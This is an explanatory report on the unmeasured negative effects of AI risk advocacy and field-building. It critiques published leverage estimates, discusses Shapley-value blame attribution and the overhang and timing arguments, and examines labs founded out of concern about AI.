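# Unmeasured negative effects of AI risk advocacy and field-building

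## What leverage estimates count and what they leave out

AI risk advocacy is public communication, campaigning and lobbying meant to reduce severe harm from advanced AI. Field-building, which some funders call capacity-building, is recruiting, training, funding and connecting people to work on that problem. People in the field distinguish both from direct work, which is the safety research or policy work itself. Advocacy and field-building overlap considerably, since future researchers often first learn about AI risk from a video or podcast.

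*AI safety fieldbuilding*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, estimates that the field grew from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025. Public interest in language models explains part of that growth. 80,000 Hours, which is itself a field-builder because it gives career advice, credits much of the rest to deliberate effort through courses, fellowships, university groups, conferences, and grants.

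Many people who do advocacy or field-building believe that it achieves more per hour or per dollar than direct work does. Leverage is the usual term for how much direct work, or how much effect on outcomes, one unit of advocacy or field-building produces. If an hour spent running a course leads to twenty hours of research that nobody would otherwise have done, the leverage is twenty. Leverage is measured against the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the action, so a student who was going to become a safety researcher anyway adds nothing to the course's leverage.

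Beliefs about leverage affect which careers people choose and where funders give money. 80,000 Hours says that field-building may be the best path even for people who would do well in research or policy. The capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving (until recently called Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety work, gave away more than $150 million in 2025. It therefore matters what the estimates behind these beliefs include. Of four published estimates, one counts careers, one rests on a survey of what influenced people, one counts years of research and one counts minutes of video.

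### The multiplier argument

Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) gives the plainest version of the reasoning behind all these leverage estimates. Bergal, a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, imagines someone with a little time to spare, who can spend it either on direct work or on persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of the friend's life. Persuading the friend almost doubles the person's lifetime contribution, because it adds a second career.

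A little algebra shows what drives the result. Say a researcher has L working hours ahead and spends t of them on persuasion, and let p be the chance that the friend enters the field because of it. Together they supply (L − t) + pL hours, where the researcher alone would have supplied L. The ratio is

1 + p − t/L.

If someone with an 80,000-hour career spends 100 hours persuading another person to do the same work, and is certain to succeed, the two together do 1.999 times as much direct work as the first person would have done alone. This is Bergal's "almost a factor of 2". If the chance of success is one in ten, the expected ratio falls to about 1.1. But the leverage on the hours spent persuading is pL/t, where p is the chance of success, L is the length of a career and t is the time spent on persuasion. Even at one in ten, that comes to 80 hours of direct work for each hour of persuasion.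 The argument is therefore hard to refute by disputing success rates, because a career is so much longer than the time it takes to try to persuade someone.

Bergal names two premises: how good the researcher's own direct work would have been, and how easy it is to persuade people of similar talent. The estimate also depends on a third, which is what the friend goes on to do. If v is the value of the friend's career relative to the researcher's, the leverage becomes pvL/t. The simple version sets v to 1. But a friend who joins the field, becomes expert in modern AI and then spends thirty years on capabilities work (work that makes AI systems more powerful or useful, whatever its motive) might have a v of zero, or below zero if faster progress is harmful. When v is negative, the same factors that made the multiplier large increase the harm.

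### Counting careers

80,000 Hours applies the argument to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety and helps its students find jobs. Since 2021 BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now hold full-time AI safety roles. 80,000 Hours supposes that the courses made each of those people around 10% more likely to join the field. That would credit BlueDot with about 100 careers, or roughly fourteen for each of its seven staff.

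The 10% figure is an unmeasured guess that 80,000 Hours describes as cautious, and it does look cautious as an estimate of benefits. At 2%, the courses would still have added 20 careers, nearly three for each of the seven staff members. The figure would have to fall to 0.7% before they added only one career per staff member. It would therefore be hard to overturn the conclusion by arguing that most students would have entered the field anyway.

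80,000 Hours concedes in a note that the true figure is more complicated. Some alumni will take safety jobs later, others will leave the field, future students will add to the total, and BlueDot's volunteers and course facilitators deserve part of the credit. It still considers 100 a reasonable approximation. These complications all concern the size of the benefit. The estimate counts each of the thousand roles as a gain and deducts nothing for roles that turn out badly. It counts the other 6,000 or so people as zero. That is close enough for the many who probably went back to their old jobs a bit better informed, but it is a poor estimate for anyone who took a new understanding of AI to a company racing to build it. The page gives no count of such people, if there are any.

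### What a survey of insiders can show

The closest thing to evidence of how much programs change careers comes from two surveys that Bergal's team ran in 2020 and 2023. The 2023 survey covered 329 people who were working, or seemed likely to work, on what the team considered impactful efforts against global catastrophic risks. The team asked them to list, without prompting, the four influences that had mattered most to their current career path. Sixty percent named at least one program or organization that the team was funding. University groups were named most often, by 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20% and effective altruism conferences at 12%. Eleven percent named the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent voice on AI risk.

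This is a survey result and contains no formula. To get from it to leverage one needs to know what the same people would have done without the program, and a top-four influence can mean very different things. Bergal gathered testimonials that show how different. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said the organization "definitely wouldn't exist" without MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with mentors. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker, thought that finding people at Oxford who already took AI safety seriously had sped her up by perhaps six months, though it also led her to a first fellowship. Julian Hazell, another grantmaker, would probably have ended up in AI governance regardless, only later and less well prepared. A whole organization and a six-month head start would each appear in the survey as one tick against a name. (Bergal says openly that the testimonials are partly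 cherry-picked.)

Bergal also acknowledges limits in the survey. The team recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through organizations that do capacity-building. Respondents knew that a funder of these programs was asking the questions, which may have brought those programs to mind. The answers mostly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022, before the boom in public attention to AI. 80,000 Hours cites the survey as support for field-building and gives the result as "over 60%" of several hundred people in the field, without mentioning these limits.

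A more basic problem for anyone interested in harm is that the team surveyed people who had entered, or were entering, work it approved of. Such a survey can find successes of any size but not failures, even with better sampling of the same group. Someone who attended a university group, learned that AI was going to be enormous and took a job training larger models was unlikely to receive the questionnaire, as was a gifted student who found the local group off-putting and went into biology.

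Even for the people the survey did reach, observers may disagree about whether the influence on them was good or bad, and counting influences doesn't help settle this. The respondents included employees of AI labs. In the discussion under Bergal's essay, one commenter hoped that recent recruiting would not produce many new lab employees and called that "a plus not a minus". That commenter would count a lab hire as negative or at best neutral, while a funder who values lab safety teams would count the same hire as a success.

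Bergal's comparison of capacity-building with direct work is a judgment. Bergal says there is no rigorous method behind it and does not calculate a ratio from the survey. In 2021, while splitting time between technical grantmaking and capacity-building, Bergal came to think the capacity-building team was several times more impactful, maybe ten times. The gap now seems smaller to Bergal because the technical opportunities have improved, but Bergal still concludes that many recent hires at safety organizations, including the safety teams at the AI company Anthropic, could found or help start capacity-building groups and would do more good that way.

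### Counting years of research

Three years earlier, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and field-building, had attempted a much more explicit estimate. Its *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) measured programs in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work done today by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning community, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (the study of how to make AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them). A year of work by other people or on other topics can count for more or less than one QARY.

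For each participant the model computes

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (labor × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt,

where the integral runs over the sixty years after the program starts. Scientist-equivalence is an exchange rate between jobs: a professor counts as ten scientists, an engineer or a doctoral student as a tenth of one. Relevance is an exchange rate between topics. The benefit of a program is the expected total with the program minus the expected total without it, and dividing by cost in millions of dollars gives the score.

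In the write-up's toy example, a program spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, who would work for 58 years, from year 2 to year 60. With the program, they would work on adversarial robustness, scored at relevance 1. Without it, they would do research of limited relevance to safety, scored at 0. The program therefore adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student, or 11.6 in total, which is 58 per million dollars.

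The table below shows the results with the Center's actual inputs. The last row is a comparison case in which a donor pays a very able scientist for one year to study trojans, which are hidden triggers that make an AI model misbehave.

| Program | Cost | Benefit (QARYs) | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (ten days for selected high school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
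| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Paying a scientist directly | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

These numbers describe programs as they ran around 2023, and the Center had already discontinued one that it evaluated, a summer course for undergraduates. They are still useful, partly because they are not favorable to every student program. Compared with paying a scientist, stipends did twice as well, the student group did slightly worse, and the Atlas Fellowship did more than thirty times worse. The model also covers only technical research, so it doesn't count any benefit from people who went into policy.

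The Center called its assumptions "first-pass guesses", and its intermediate results show how heavily the estimates depend on them. With only cost and headcount as inputs, undergraduate stipends produced 560 QARYs per million dollars. Adding career probabilities and the exchange rates between jobs raised the estimate to 2,600, and adding ability and relevance raised it to 18,000. It fell to 340 after the Center allowed for changing productivity, people leaving AI research, and a discount of 20% a year on later work. The Center also observed that two plausible views about which topics are relevant could change the final impact by a factor of a thousand.

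This model's formula has no separate term for harm. A negative relevance score could represent it, but the lowest score in the published write-up is 0. The model allows that participants may drift to less relevant topics after a doctorate, but in the examples given, their relevance only falls toward zero. Zero is a reasonable score for irrelevant research, but if speeding up AI is bad, research that does so should score below zero.

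In the toy case, giving capabilities research a negative score could raise or lower the program's estimated benefit. Suppose that a year of capabilities research scores −1, undoing a year of robustness research. If all ten students would have done capabilities research without the program, the program deserves credit for diverting them, and its benefit doubles to 23.2 QARYs. If none of them would have gone into AI otherwise, and half of the research they do as a result is capabilities research, the gains and losses cancel and the program's net benefit is zero. Some of the real programs owe part of their score to creating additional AI researchers, so it matters which case better describes their students. The Center published its code with a guide to the inputs, *Documentation of parameter values for CAIS's cost-benefit models*, and its write-up invited people with different views to propose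 their own models.

### Counting minutes watched

Careers and research years suit field-building. For advocacy, the most careful public attempt to put a price on results concerns YouTube. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, collected viewing figures and costs for a set of channels and asked what a dollar buys. They started with video because the data were easiest to get, and hoped to move on to books, podcasts, lobbying and research. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

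views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm.

The first three factors give minutes of attention. Qa is the quality of the audience, set at 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population and higher for people with more influence. Qf is the fidelity of the message, meaning how well the video gets its point across compared with an average video by Robert Miles, the best-known AI safety YouTuber. Qm is how closely the message matches what the person making the estimate wants people to hear.

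Suppose a 12-minute video costs $20,000 and gets 300,000 views, and people watch a third of it on average. That is 1.2 million minutes, or 60 per dollar. If the audience scores 5, the fidelity 0.5 and the message a full 1, the video delivers 150 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels delivered between 150 and 300. They compared this with paying people the average world wage to watch (10 minutes per dollar) and with a Super Bowl advertisement (about 24, after an adjustment for its mostly American audience).

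Unlike the counts of careers, this formula allows for harm, because Qm ranges from −1 to 1. If the message someone most wants to spread is that people should take up careers in AI safety, a video calling for a pause in AI development might score 0.5, and a video urging the fastest possible acceleration would score −1. In the invented example, a score of −1 turns 150 minutes per dollar into −150.

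The trouble is that Qm grades what a video says, and most of the harms that critics worry about come from videos that say just what their makers intended. Imagine a clear, accurate film about how powerful AI may soon become. Most viewers are alarmed, and one decides to invest in it. The message was perfect. The damage came through the viewer, and the place for that is Qa. Abramovitch and Chen noticed this. They wrote that the audience value "could, in theory, be negative", as when it would be better if someone's internet connection failed before the video loaded, and suggested ignoring the possibility. Yet they were willing to let the same factor rise as high as a billion, for an audience consisting only of the President of the United States. So one influential viewer may count for a billion ordinary ones on the way up, and the scale stops at zero on the way down. (A negative Qa would also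 need careful handling. Multiply it by a negative Qm and the product is positive.)

People in the discussion under the post disagreed about how large the weights should be, but all the weights they mentioned were positive. Michaël Trazzi, whose TikTok videos had scored 18 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, supplied his own data and got 389. Robert Miles calculated that the estimate had overstated his funding and missed his most-watched videos, and so understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. Abramovitch and Chen did not accept all of this, because they count a creator's unpaid time as a cost. Michael Dickens, who suspected that the first minute someone watches is worth far more than the hundredth, re-ranked the channels by views per dollar and found Trazzi's TikTok channel at the top.

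These corrections are large, but even a fifteenfold change in either direction leaves a positive estimate of a channel's value positive. Counting an omitted harm could make the estimate negative.

Another commenter objected that watching a video changes nothing in itself, and that the estimate should include what viewers do afterwards. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which works mostly through newspapers and magazines, said his group had surveyed audiences and found that on average 22% of people lastingly changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk. That is a much better measure of persuasion than a view count, but it still counts every changed mind as a success, even though a person who comes to believe that AI might end the world can respond by starting an AI company.

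Leaving all this out may do little damage when the only question is which of two similar channels to fund. A minute of AI risk video probably does about the same harm, if any, on both, so counting it wouldn't change their ranking. The omission matters more when someone compares video with research, or with doing nothing, and people do use the numbers that way. Abramovitch warned against large shifts in funding based on the post. Chen's introduction to the same estimate, on the website of Manifund, which funds such videos, mentioned the idea of a fellowship for video creators at a venue called Mox. Mox later advertised a paid, full-time fellowship with twenty places. Its pitch opens with the claim that a dollar yields about 120 viewer minutes, described there as "remarkable efficiency".

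### Why field-builders think backfires are rare

These authors all know that the work can go wrong. 80,000 Hours has a section on how field-building can backfire. Field-builders may steer people toward work that is harmful, or less useful than what they would have done otherwise. The people they recruit may do a promising job badly or alienate potential allies. Others may stay away because they got a poor first impression of AI safety or advice that didn't suit them. The most capable people may be the easiest to lose, since they often have high standards and good alternatives.

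80,000 Hours has seen all of these harms happen but thinks they are much rarer than the good outcomes, for three reasons. First, field-building mostly prompts people to think harder about their careers and understand their options, without forcing anyone into a particular path. Second, people tend to notice when advice doesn't fit them, so good suggestions have a more lasting effect than bad ones. Third, a single bad impression probably seldom puts someone off for good, and even a mediocre introduction often makes people curious, though it is hard to survey those who never got involved.

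These points are sensible, but they are more about whether advice serves the person who receives it than whether it serves everyone else. A young engineer who discovers AI through a safety course and thrives at a company building frontier models would think the advice suited her and have no reason to reject it. The safeguard that 80,000 Hours describes, people noticing a bad match, would therefore not work in her case.

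The harm from bad outcomes depends on their size as well as their rarity. The same guide argues that talent is heavy-tailed, meaning that the top performers are considerably more productive than their peers, and gives this as a reason to recruit highly skilled people. If a few recruits do much of the good, a few may also do much of the harm, and one bad outcome in a hundred could outweigh the other ninety-nine. Finding out whether this has happened would require evidence about particular people and companies.

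Bergal discusses harm in an appendix, which lists three mechanisms: misrepresenting key ideas to broad audiences, alienating people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, and empowering individuals who make the field worse. Bergal calls these effects "real and material" but judges that the benefits have probably outweighed them substantially, even after counting the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and donor to the field who was convicted of fraud. This is Bergal's personal best guess from an overall look at the record. Bergal mentions having heard arguments that large classes of effort did disproportionate harm, but largely leaves them aside because they are not the essay's main subject. The essay gives no figure for any harm that readers could use to check its conclusion.

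Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research and does not work on capacity-building, supports this verdict. He told Bergal that this kind of work had gone quite well historically and had probably left the field in a much better position. People like Shlegeris have watched the recruits closely for years, so their judgment has some value, but the recruits they know best are mostly the ones who stayed.

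80,000 Hours acknowledges that some people think the field has done more harm than good, for instance by advertising AI's economic potential or by tying AI safety to liberal politics. It replies that these critics can still support the specific projects that seem beneficial, and Bergal likewise recommends judging interventions one at a time. This is right, since a workshop for legislators and a coding bootcamp may carry quite different dangers. But it requires estimating the harm from each intervention, and tracing harms as far along the causal chain as benefits.

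The published write-ups of the four estimates put no number on any of these:

- AI companies that people founded because they were worried about AI, and that went on to build more capable systems.
- Investment and government interest that warnings about powerful AI attracted to building it.
- Recruits who moved into capabilities work, or whose safety research made AI products more useful and easier to sell.
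- Organized political opposition, and views on AI risk hardening along party lines.
- Lost credibility, through scandals or through predictions that looked wrong, and the able people and potential allies who stayed away as a result.
- The good that recruits would have done in the careers they gave up.

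## Choosing the comparison and deciding whether faster AI is a harm

Anyone estimating the size of these omissions must decide, before looking at evidence, which events to attribute to field-building, how to divide the blame when others also contributed, whether to estimate the effects of past spending or of the next dollar, and whether it is bad for powerful AI to come sooner. Some people who reach opposite verdicts on field-building agree fairly well about what happened and differ mostly on these questions.

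### Which events to count

Whether field-building looks harmful depends heavily on which outcomes one counts as its results. In the discussion under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a critic wrote that field-building, loosely construed, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which are frontier labs (companies that train the most capable AI models of their time). If one counts these labs ("and it's not clear that you should"), the critic added, field-building has probably been "strongly net negative to date".

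Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, answered that anyone who counts costs that broadly has to count benefits just as broadly. If field-building is blamed for a lab because the lab's founders had been part of the movement, it should also get credit for everything else that came out of the movement. Habryka's examples include the movement's long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, and its position as one of the few places people turn to when deciding what to do about AI. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm of the labs making powerful AI arrive earlier. He didn't think this settled the matter, and still called a strongly negative total "pretty plausible". Bergal found the critic less persuasive than Habryka did, and expects that a world without the movement would be facing the risks "more blindly and with less time to usefully prepare".

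An example with invented numbers shows why harm and good should be counted equally broadly. The unit is a career-equivalent, the value of one additional career in AI safety. Suppose that a course added 100 career-equivalents, the labs did 1,500 of harm, and the whole movement, including the course, did 2,000 of good. Setting the labs' harm against the course alone gives −1,400, which is a mistake because it leaves out the rest of the movement's good. Setting it against the whole movement gives +500. But if the movement did only 1,000 of good, the total is −500, so counting evenly doesn't by itself show that field-building did more good than harm, and someone still has to estimate both amounts.

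Which effects to count depends on what the estimate is for. A donor deciding whether to fund one more course needs to know what that course would change, which doesn't include the founding of DeepMind. Someone asking whether the movement as a whole has been good for the world has to include the labs. But some of the benefits in that broader estimate may only repair damage that is also in it. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, points out in his critical history *What just happened?* (2026) that while at OpenAI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, helped create the race that Anthropic now says it must stay in. Crediting the movement with a careful competitor while leaving out its part in starting the competition would be another case of uneven counting.

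Habryka also objected that field-building is too mixed for one verdict. He believes some of it is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. His rough test is whether recruits end up in places where the incentives favor building more powerful AI or becoming personally powerful, or in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on. If he is right, an average over both kinds won't help a funder much.

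### Dividing the blame

The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, blames people from the movement for much of the work that made large language models possible, but concedes that it might all have happened without them. Not knowing the counterfactual is the usual difficulty, but even if we knew it, there would still be a problem with the arithmetic.

Suppose advocates convinced a founder that powerful AI was coming, the founder started a lab, and an investor paid for it. If any one of the three had not acted, there would have been no lab. If the lab does 600 career-equivalents of harm, a simple counterfactual makes each of the three responsible for all 600, so the harm attributed to them adds up to 1,800, three times what the lab did.

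*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) recommends a measure from game theory that avoids this. A party's Shapley value is the average change in the outcome when it joins, taken over all the orders in which the parties could join one at a time. Three parties can join in six orders. The lab is founded only when the last party joins, and each party is last in two of the orders, so each is assigned a third of the harm, or 200.

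Now suppose there is a second investor who would have paid if the first had declined. The lab needs the advocates, the founder and either investor. These four parties can be added in 24 orders. The advocates complete the required set in ten of them, the founder in ten, and each investor in two.

| Party | All three necessary: counterfactual | All three necessary: Shapley | One spare investor: counterfactual | One spare investor: Shapley |
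|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates | −600 | −200 | −600 | −250 |
| Founder | −600 | −200 | −600 | −250 |
| Investor | −600 | −200 | 0 | −50 |
| Spare investor | not present | not present | 0 | −50 |
| Sum | −1,800 | −600 | −1,200 | −600 |

So when money is easy to find, blame moves from the investor to the advocates and the founder. With ten willing investors, the advocates and the founder would each bear about 49%. It seems odd to charge 50 to a spare investor who did nothing, so an estimator may prefer to treat the availability of funding as part of the background. The investors then bear no share of the harm, and the advocates and the founder split it evenly.

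The advocates might have been replaceable too. If a founder would have read about powerful AI somewhere else, the advocates' counterfactual harm falls to zero. That is often a fair defense, but it has a weakness that Sempere illustrates with GPT-2, OpenAI's early language model. If ten people each copy the model and release it, and the first release does all the damage, each can truthfully say that the other nine would have done it anyway. Nobody is then to blame under the simple counterfactual, while the Shapley value assigns each person a tenth of the blame. Ngo thinks something like this happened among safety-minded researchers at the labs. They justified their work by saying that someone else would do it, when that person would most likely have been another safety-minded researcher with the same excuse.

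*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for cases where parties cooperate. Using it prevents some bad choices. In one of Sempere's examples, two donors with $1,000 each can jointly fund a project worth 15 units of good, or separately fund two projects worth 10 each. If both maximize counterfactual impact, each counts the full 15 and they choose the joint project, producing 15 units instead of 20. But if one donor has already paid into the joint project and can't take the money back, the other adds 15 by joining or 10 by funding a separate project. A donor who counted only half of the 15 in order to share credit would compare 7.5 with 10 and pick the worse option.

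An advocate deciding whether to give a talk that might inspire a new lab should count the whole expected damage, including whatever the founder and the investor would do in response, rather than a third of it. Shares are more useful for adding up the accounts of several organizations without counting the same lab three times, but they depend on how one groups people. If the "advocates" were a writer, a conference organizer and a friend who made the introduction, and all three were necessary, the lab had five causes and advocacy's share rises from one third to three fifths. Sempere found the same effect in a made-up vaccination campaign, where splitting the government into ten agencies cut a charity's credit from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000.

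Any rule for attributing outcomes has to apply equally to good and bad ones. The 10% that 80,000 Hours credits to BlueDot's courses is a counterfactual figure, so harms set against it should be counterfactual too. Double counting can inflate benefits as easily as harms. If someone in the Coefficient Giving survey named four programs, and all four were necessary, the whole career could be credited to each of them.

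### Past totals and the next dollar

Go back to the case where the movement did 1,000 career-equivalents of good and the labs 1,500 of harm. That record is 500 in the red. But the labs exist now, whatever a donor does, and the next million dollars might buy five safety careers at the price of half a career-equivalent in extra acceleration. It would be a good purchase at the end of a bad history. (The reverse can happen too, if a field with a fine record runs out of good people to recruit.)

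Bergal believes new programs are in roughly this position. People unconcerned with catastrophic risk have brought so much money and interest into AI that future field-building should accelerate it much less than past field-building did, and for most programs Bergal expects the ratio of useful talent added to acceleration caused to look "extremely favorable". This is easy to believe because the industry is now so large that one more engineer makes little difference. Capital spending by five technology companies now exceeds global investment in oil and natural gas production, according to a figure Ngo quotes.

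One commenter from the MATS fellowship guessed that a program's good and harm would roughly cancel if it produced one new safety researcher for every hundred new capabilities researchers, though one for every ten "isn't crazy" either. MATS alumni hold about eight safety jobs for each capabilities job. That ratio leaves a comfortable margin, because the program would only break even if one capabilities recruit did about eight times as much harm as one safety recruit does good.

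But the commenter was comparing median researchers, and the criticism of past field-building is mostly about a handful of founders and research leaders. Much of the expected harm from additional funding may come from the small chance of producing another such person. Suppose a million-dollar program has one chance in 1,000 of leading to a lab that does 1,500 career-equivalents of damage. The expected loss is 1.5 career-equivalents, three times the 0.5 assumed above, though the five new careers still outweigh it. At one chance in 300, they would no longer outweigh it. Nobody knows the real probability. It is probably lower than in 2010, since a new lab now has to compete with very large companies, but Ngo reports talking to several people in AI governance who are considering starting a Europe-wide AI project because they like European values.

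So the past still matters as evidence, both about how often rare disasters happen and about whose forecasts to trust. Ngo generally distrusts reasoning about marginal effects. He compares it to the plan of an investor who agrees that the market is a bubble but promises to sell just before it drops. That plan depends on guessing what other people will do while they are guessing too, and it makes the bubble bigger in the meantime. He thinks people should choose as if they were deciding for a much wider group than themselves.

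Ngo's accusation is about rationalization and lost integrity. He doesn't claim to know that accelerating AI has been bad for the world, because he thinks that judgment takes large-scale reasoning about consequences that he can't do reliably. A reader objected that the people he criticizes had always said some acceleration could be worth it, so the size of the harm has to matter. The reader is right if the goal is to estimate the harm, because a suspicion about motives can't be counted in the estimate. But it is a reason to be wary of any counterfactual that excuses the person offering it.

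### Whether sooner is worse

So far, this report has treated faster AI development as a harm. The straightforward reason is that safety research, laws and institutions take time to develop, so if powerful AI arrives two years early, people have two fewer years to prepare.

A commenter called Raemon, in the discussion under *What just happened?*, gave a sharper version. AI companies have commercial reasons to fix problems that customers and politicians can see. Those problems surface whenever AI gets strong enough to cause them, and people then have about as long to deal with them whether it happens early or late. Speed therefore takes time away mainly from the obscure problems, which no company will pay to solve and which may need years of thought beforehand. (Another reader replied that a problem clear enough to make a company act may not be clear enough to make the world stop and wait,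 so the time afterwards isn't guaranteed either.)

Extra time helps only if people use it, and one commenter doubted that they would have. If everyone worried about AI had stayed away from the labs fifteen years ago, this commenter argued, Google, Facebook and Nvidia would have carried on anyway, a bit more slowly. Researchers would have been studying alignment without powerful models, and advocates would have approached senators as complete outsiders, with no worried chief executives to quote. Bergal describes a similar world, where AI develops more slowly but people face the danger blindly. The argument is reasonable for the early years, when there was little to experiment on, but it is harder to apply to a year of delay now, when there are capable models and many more people to study them.

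### The overhang argument

A more ambitious defense is that faster development can make AI safer by reducing overhang, meaning unused resources, such as computing power, money or easy ideas, that AI developers could suddenly put to use. The larger the overhang, the more abruptly AI may improve once they do. If developers use these resources as they become available, progress comes in smaller steps and people have time to react to each one.

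Paul Christiano, who did early alignment research at OpenAI, applied this argument to his own work. He had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Critics blame RLHF for making chatbots commercially attractive. Christiano defended his decision in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), writing in a passage Ngo quotes that avoiding RLHF would have left people underestimating AI for longer, with slower progress at first and "faster and more abrupt change later". He would prefer that transformative AI cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because spending that starts low can jump further. Elsewhere he compared weak investment in AI agents to "dry tinder".

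In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, applied the idea to the whole field. He described four futures, in which human-level AI comes soon or late and then improves slowly or fast, and said many at the company thought the safest was the one where it comes soon and improves slowly. An early start would leave less of a compute overhang, and a slow takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it) would let people solve safety problems by trial and error.

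*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* lays out the steps that this requires. Unused computing power has to be low now compared with later, and time during takeoff has to be worth more than time before it. Even then the gain from a slower takeoff must exceed the loss from an earlier one. In symbols, let acceleration bring the start of takeoff forward by a years and lengthen it by b years, and let a year of preparation be worth w before takeoff and W during it. Acceleration helps only if

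bW > aw.

If AI comes two years early and takeoff lasts six months longer, safety research benefits overall only if a year of it during takeoff is worth more than four years before. That could be true, because researchers would have the dangerous systems to study. But if takeoff gets no longer, the two years of research are lost with no gain to offset them.

Ngo objects that people have been able to justify speeding up almost anything this way. They choose the input they want to work on and assume that some other input will hold progress back later. One person speeds up algorithmic progress, another investment, another public understanding of what AI can do, and someone in Washington works on visas for AI researchers. Each argument relies on a bottleneck that somebody else is removing, which Ngo calls the "bottleneck of the gaps". He starts from the assumption that doing things earlier lets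 people do more later, and that advances in AI compound.

The supply of chips was the best remaining candidate for a bottleneck. Ngo thinks it has failed as well, since progress in AI has itself drawn enormous sums into building more hardware. Altman, who had warned of a compute overhang, turned out to be planning to raise huge amounts of money for new chip factories. Many safety researchers also now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors with no new chips at all. If that is coming, using up spare hardware early has bought no safety and has brought the singularity closer. (Ngo doesn't expect it himself. His point is that the same people can't hold both views.)

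Some people who might have defended the overhang argument have given it up. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on supervising AI at tasks that people struggle to check, disagreed with much of Ngo's essay but said that the overhang arguments seem "bad or half-baked in retrospect". Another reader, who was once strongly convinced by the argument, now thinks that if the boom in language models had come four years later, the better chips available by then wouldn't have made it go much faster.

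An estimator shouldn't grant an overhang credit by default. Anyone claiming one ought to name the resource, explain why it would otherwise have built up, and say how much longer takeoff will last as a result. This may be possible in some cases. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* notes that unused computing power would grow if a government banned large training runs while factories went on making chips. Advocates of a pause would then have to count the overhang as a possible harm of the pause.

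### Faster AI for its own sake

Some people also want powerful AI soon because of what it could do. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes an unusually careful case for this. The argument carries some weight coming from the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced many people to AI risk. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone now alive will die, mostly of causes that a superintelligence might cure.

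A toy calculation shows why this favors speed. Say that people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,000 if superintelligence went well. Launching it raises their life expectancy as long as

(1 − p) × 1,000 > 40,

where p is the chance that it kills everyone at once. The launch comes out ahead for any p below 96%. Waiting can still be better if safety research is quickly bringing p down. Bostrom allows for that in his models, along with several other complications, such as extra years of life being worth less the more of them one has. He still finds that even high chances of catastrophe are often worth accepting. For many settings the best plan is to move fast until the capability exists and then pause briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Someone who shortens that last pause does harm even by this reckoning.

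The calculation counts only people who already exist. Bostrom set aside the question of what timing would minimize existential risk, and told a reader that he would not argue that the stance he had examined is correct. If possible future generations also count, making their existence slightly more likely can be worth decades of delay. Some people who stand to gain from faster AI also don't want it. Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old mathematician, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he fears the AI race will kill him before he turns 65, and he calls the accelerationist position "abhorrent".

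An estimate can separate these disputes by multiplying the number of months by which an action brings powerful AI forward by the net harm of each month. The number of months is a factual question, even if it is hard to answer. The harm per month depends partly on facts, such as how much useful preparation a month allows and whether an earlier start makes for a gentler takeoff. It also depends on value judgments about how to weigh a person dying now against people who may never be born, and how much risk some people may impose on everyone else. More data won't settle those judgments, so two careful estimators who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether bringing AI forward by a month is harmful or beneficial. The boundary and the rule for sharing blame are conventions that follow from the question being asked, so an estimator can state them at the start.

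## Estimating the effect of labs founded out of worry about AI

The most serious harm critics attribute to AI risk advocacy is that it helped create the companies now building the most powerful AI. To estimate that harm in months, an estimator has to show that worry about AI played a part in founding a lab, work out how much later the lab's achievements would have come without the lab, and judge how much of that difference remains by the time AI becomes dangerous.

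Worry about AI can help create a lab by motivating its founder, persuading donors to fund it, or attracting employees who could earn more elsewhere. A founder who privately doesn't share the worry can still benefit from donors and employees who do. So whether the founders were sincere, which people argue about a lot, matters less to the size of the effect than one might expect. It matters more for predicting how a lab will behave later.

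### DeepMind

The evidence is thinnest for DeepMind, which started in London in 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2014. *What just happened?* reports that before Shane Legg co-founded the company, he was an early participant on LessWrong and gave talks warning about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. DeepMind's early investors included Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, who both also gave money to Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute.

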